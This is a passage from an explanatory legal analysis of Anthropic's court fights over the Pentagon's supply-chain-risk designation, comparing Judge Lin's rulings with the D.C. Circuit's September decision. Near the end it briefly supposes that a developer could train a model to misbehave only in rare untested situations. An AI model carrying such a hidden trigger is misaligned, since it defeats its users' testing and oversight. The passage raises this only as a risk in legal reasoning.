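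Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken the rules for Section 3252. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but there was no evidence that anyone had considered them. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while also negotiating the contract.

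She concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext, citing the Supreme Court's 2019 census decision, which the former security officials had also cited. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. The "very close" email he sent Amodei two days after the memorandum made it even harder to believe that he considered Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

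Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had barely developed the argument. She also ruled against it on some claims involving agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She did not address the former officials' argument about punishment without trial or the taxpayers' foundation's argument about Congress giving away its lawmaking power. The human-rights groups had asked her to remind both parties that the laws of war bind them, but she did not do so in her August opinion.

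### The D.C. Circuit's decision of September 25

When the D.C. appeals court heard arguments on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both suggested that this unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of Anthropic, could justify the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, however, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

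Two days after oral argument, the judges ordered extra briefs on questions they had raised themselves. In early June, Anthropic received the Pentagon's decision on its request for reconsideration. It then asked the court to combine the case with a second petition, apparently against that decision. The parties filed more briefs in July and August. The supporters had filed their last briefs in April, so their briefs could not address the later issues.

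On September 25 the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. He considered it the Secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology. The majority found the supply-chain conclusion reasonable and rejected the First Amendment and due-process claims, according to the Clearinghouse's page on the California case.

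The due process result is surprising so soon after the *Hesai* decision. On August 19, the day after that decision, Anthropic had sent the judges a letter about a new ruling, very probably *Hesai* itself. Section 4713's shortened procedure for urgent cases may explain the result, though whether Anthropic's case was urgent enough was also disputed.

Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. The summary probably omits the word "not," because that argument would have favored the government. Henderson could have accepted the government's reading of the definition and dissented only on procedure or free speech, but then the summary would be unlikely to present this argument as the substance of her dissent.

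Neither Clearinghouse page mentions any use of the amicus briefs in the September opinions. The result was closest to Joel Thayer's argument, in the only amicus brief supporting the government, that an official may act on the risk created by a supplier's control of a vital product even if nobody has planned sabotage. But the government's lawyers had made much the same argument at four times the length, so the similarity does not show that his brief influenced the result.

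### What happened to each argument

| Argument | Main supporters who made it | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government punished Anthropic for its speech | FIRE and its partners, the ACLU and CDT, the federal employees' union, the investors | Accepted it; cited the AI employees, the investors and the trade associations on the chilling effect | April: saw mainly financial harm. September: rejected it |
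| Changing Claude would be compelled speech | FIRE and its partners | Did not decide | April: did not discuss it. September: found no First Amendment violation |
| The statute covers sabotage, not open contract terms | Rozenshtein, the former military leaders, the former judges, the taxpayers' foundation | Accepted it for Section 3252; cited no supporter | April: left it open. September: upheld the Section 4713 designation |
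| Anthropic was entitled to notice and a proper procedure | Industry Trade Associations, the Foundation for American Innovation | Accepted it | April: left it open. September: found no due-process violation |
| The measures harmed suppliers | Microsoft, Industry Trade Associations, the App Association | Accepted it; cited the associations in both opinions and the App Association in March | April: weighed only Anthropic's losses |
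| Courts should not simply defer on national security | The former judges, the former security officials | Agreed, and found that the Section 3252 designation failed even with maximum deference | April: would not "lightly override" the Pentagon. September: left the balancing of risks to the Secretary |
| The two restrictions are right | The Catholic theologians; the AI employees on technical grounds | Not a question for the court | April: expressed no view |

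The supporters' briefs did not necessarily influence the rulings that match them, because Anthropic made many of the same arguments. Its D.C. brief, like Rozenshtein's, argued that Congress had meant to target deliberate sabotage.

Some arguments came too late to have influenced the court. Lin wrote in March that national security does not excuse judges from doing their job, but the former judges did not file their brief on that subject with her until June. The Foundation for American Innovation stressed Hegseth's duty to consider less intrusive measures, and Lin found that he had failed to do so. But the foundation had sent its March brief to the D.C. judges, who did not act on the point when they refused the stay.

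The lack of a citation also proves little. Lin may have found Rozenshtein's brief helpful but preferred to cite the statute, because a judge who can base a conclusion on a statute's text doesn't need to cite a law professor as well.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The courts reviewed different measures. Lin judged a government-wide ban, an attempted private boycott and the Section 3252 designation together, and their breadth was central to her reasoning. She pointed out in March that if officials feared only that Claude might fail in battle, they had no reason to stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using it to design a website. The D.C. judges reviewed only the narrower Section 4713 designation. That designation is much closer to what a wary customer would do, so it is easier to believe that the Pentagon would have made it even if Amodei had said nothing in public.

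The looser wording of Section 4713 also helped the government in Washington. Lin concluded that a stubborn supplier is not an adversary, but that does not settle whether it is a person who might manipulate a product. The difference in wording could explain why the courts reached opposite results on the statutes, but not why they disagreed on free speech and due process, where the same Constitution applied.

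The two courts also gave different weight to some of the same facts. In April, the D.C. judges treated Amodei's leaked memo, which accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of "straight up lies," as evidence of a broken relationship. Lin gave it no weight because the press published it only after Hegseth had signed the designation, so it could not have been one of his reasons. The courts could both be right, because the D.C. judges were asking whether the Pentagon should have to deal with Anthropic in April, while Lin was asking why Hegseth had acted in March.

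The courts disagreed more directly about the questions an Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon supplier about Claude's use in an operation. The D.C. judges treated the questions as part of a disagreement over what the contract allowed. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The judges disagreed most deeply about trust. Suppose the Pentagon can buy equally capable models from two companies and cannot fully inspect either one. It distrusts the first company because its chief executive has publicly criticized the department. In Lin's view, the models carry the same technical risk and the companies differ only in protected speech, so the Pentagon may not label the first a security threat on the basis of that speech. Katsas and Rao suggested at oral argument that trust in a supplier matters precisely because its models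 are hard to inspect.

Lin's position is stronger on the evidence she had. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it, and the government gave her no evidence that those tests were inadequate. The appeals judges' worry is reasonable in principle, because a developer could train a model to misbehave only in a rare situation that no tester thinks to try. But if distrust is enough to justify the label, and public criticism is a good reason for distrust, an official can label almost any critic who sells software a supply-chain risk. Lin tried to prevent this by requiring some concrete reason to suspect sabotage. The D.C. majority was more willing to leave such judgments to the Secretary, at least for the Pentagon's own purchases.

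The votes do not follow party lines neatly, though politics may have played some part. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin. George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's favor.

### Where the cases stand

Each court's ruling applied to its own case, so both remained in effect in the autumn. Lin had permanently barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's order and canceled both the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's boycott. She refused to delay her ruling even for a week, noting that the government had been under the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm. Her ruling let civilian agencies buy Claude again and let defense contractors use it for customers other than the Pentagon. The Section 4713 designation still kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts.

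On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. A majority of the court's active judges must vote for a rehearing, and they rarely do. If they granted one, they would normally set aside the September judgment and consider the arguments again, probably with new amicus briefs. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, but its docket entries end on August 26, so they do not show whether any supporters had filed in favor of the request. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

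The government's appeal in California has been on hold since April 27, when the Ninth Circuit granted the government's request to wait for the D.C. case. The government must tell the Ninth Circuit what it wants within 21 days after that case is resolved, and the rehearing request may have postponed that deadline. The appeal concerns the March injunction, which Lin's final ruling has since replaced. The government would normally have to appeal the final ruling separately within 60 days, by late October. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the California case, last revised on October 19, mentions no such appeal.
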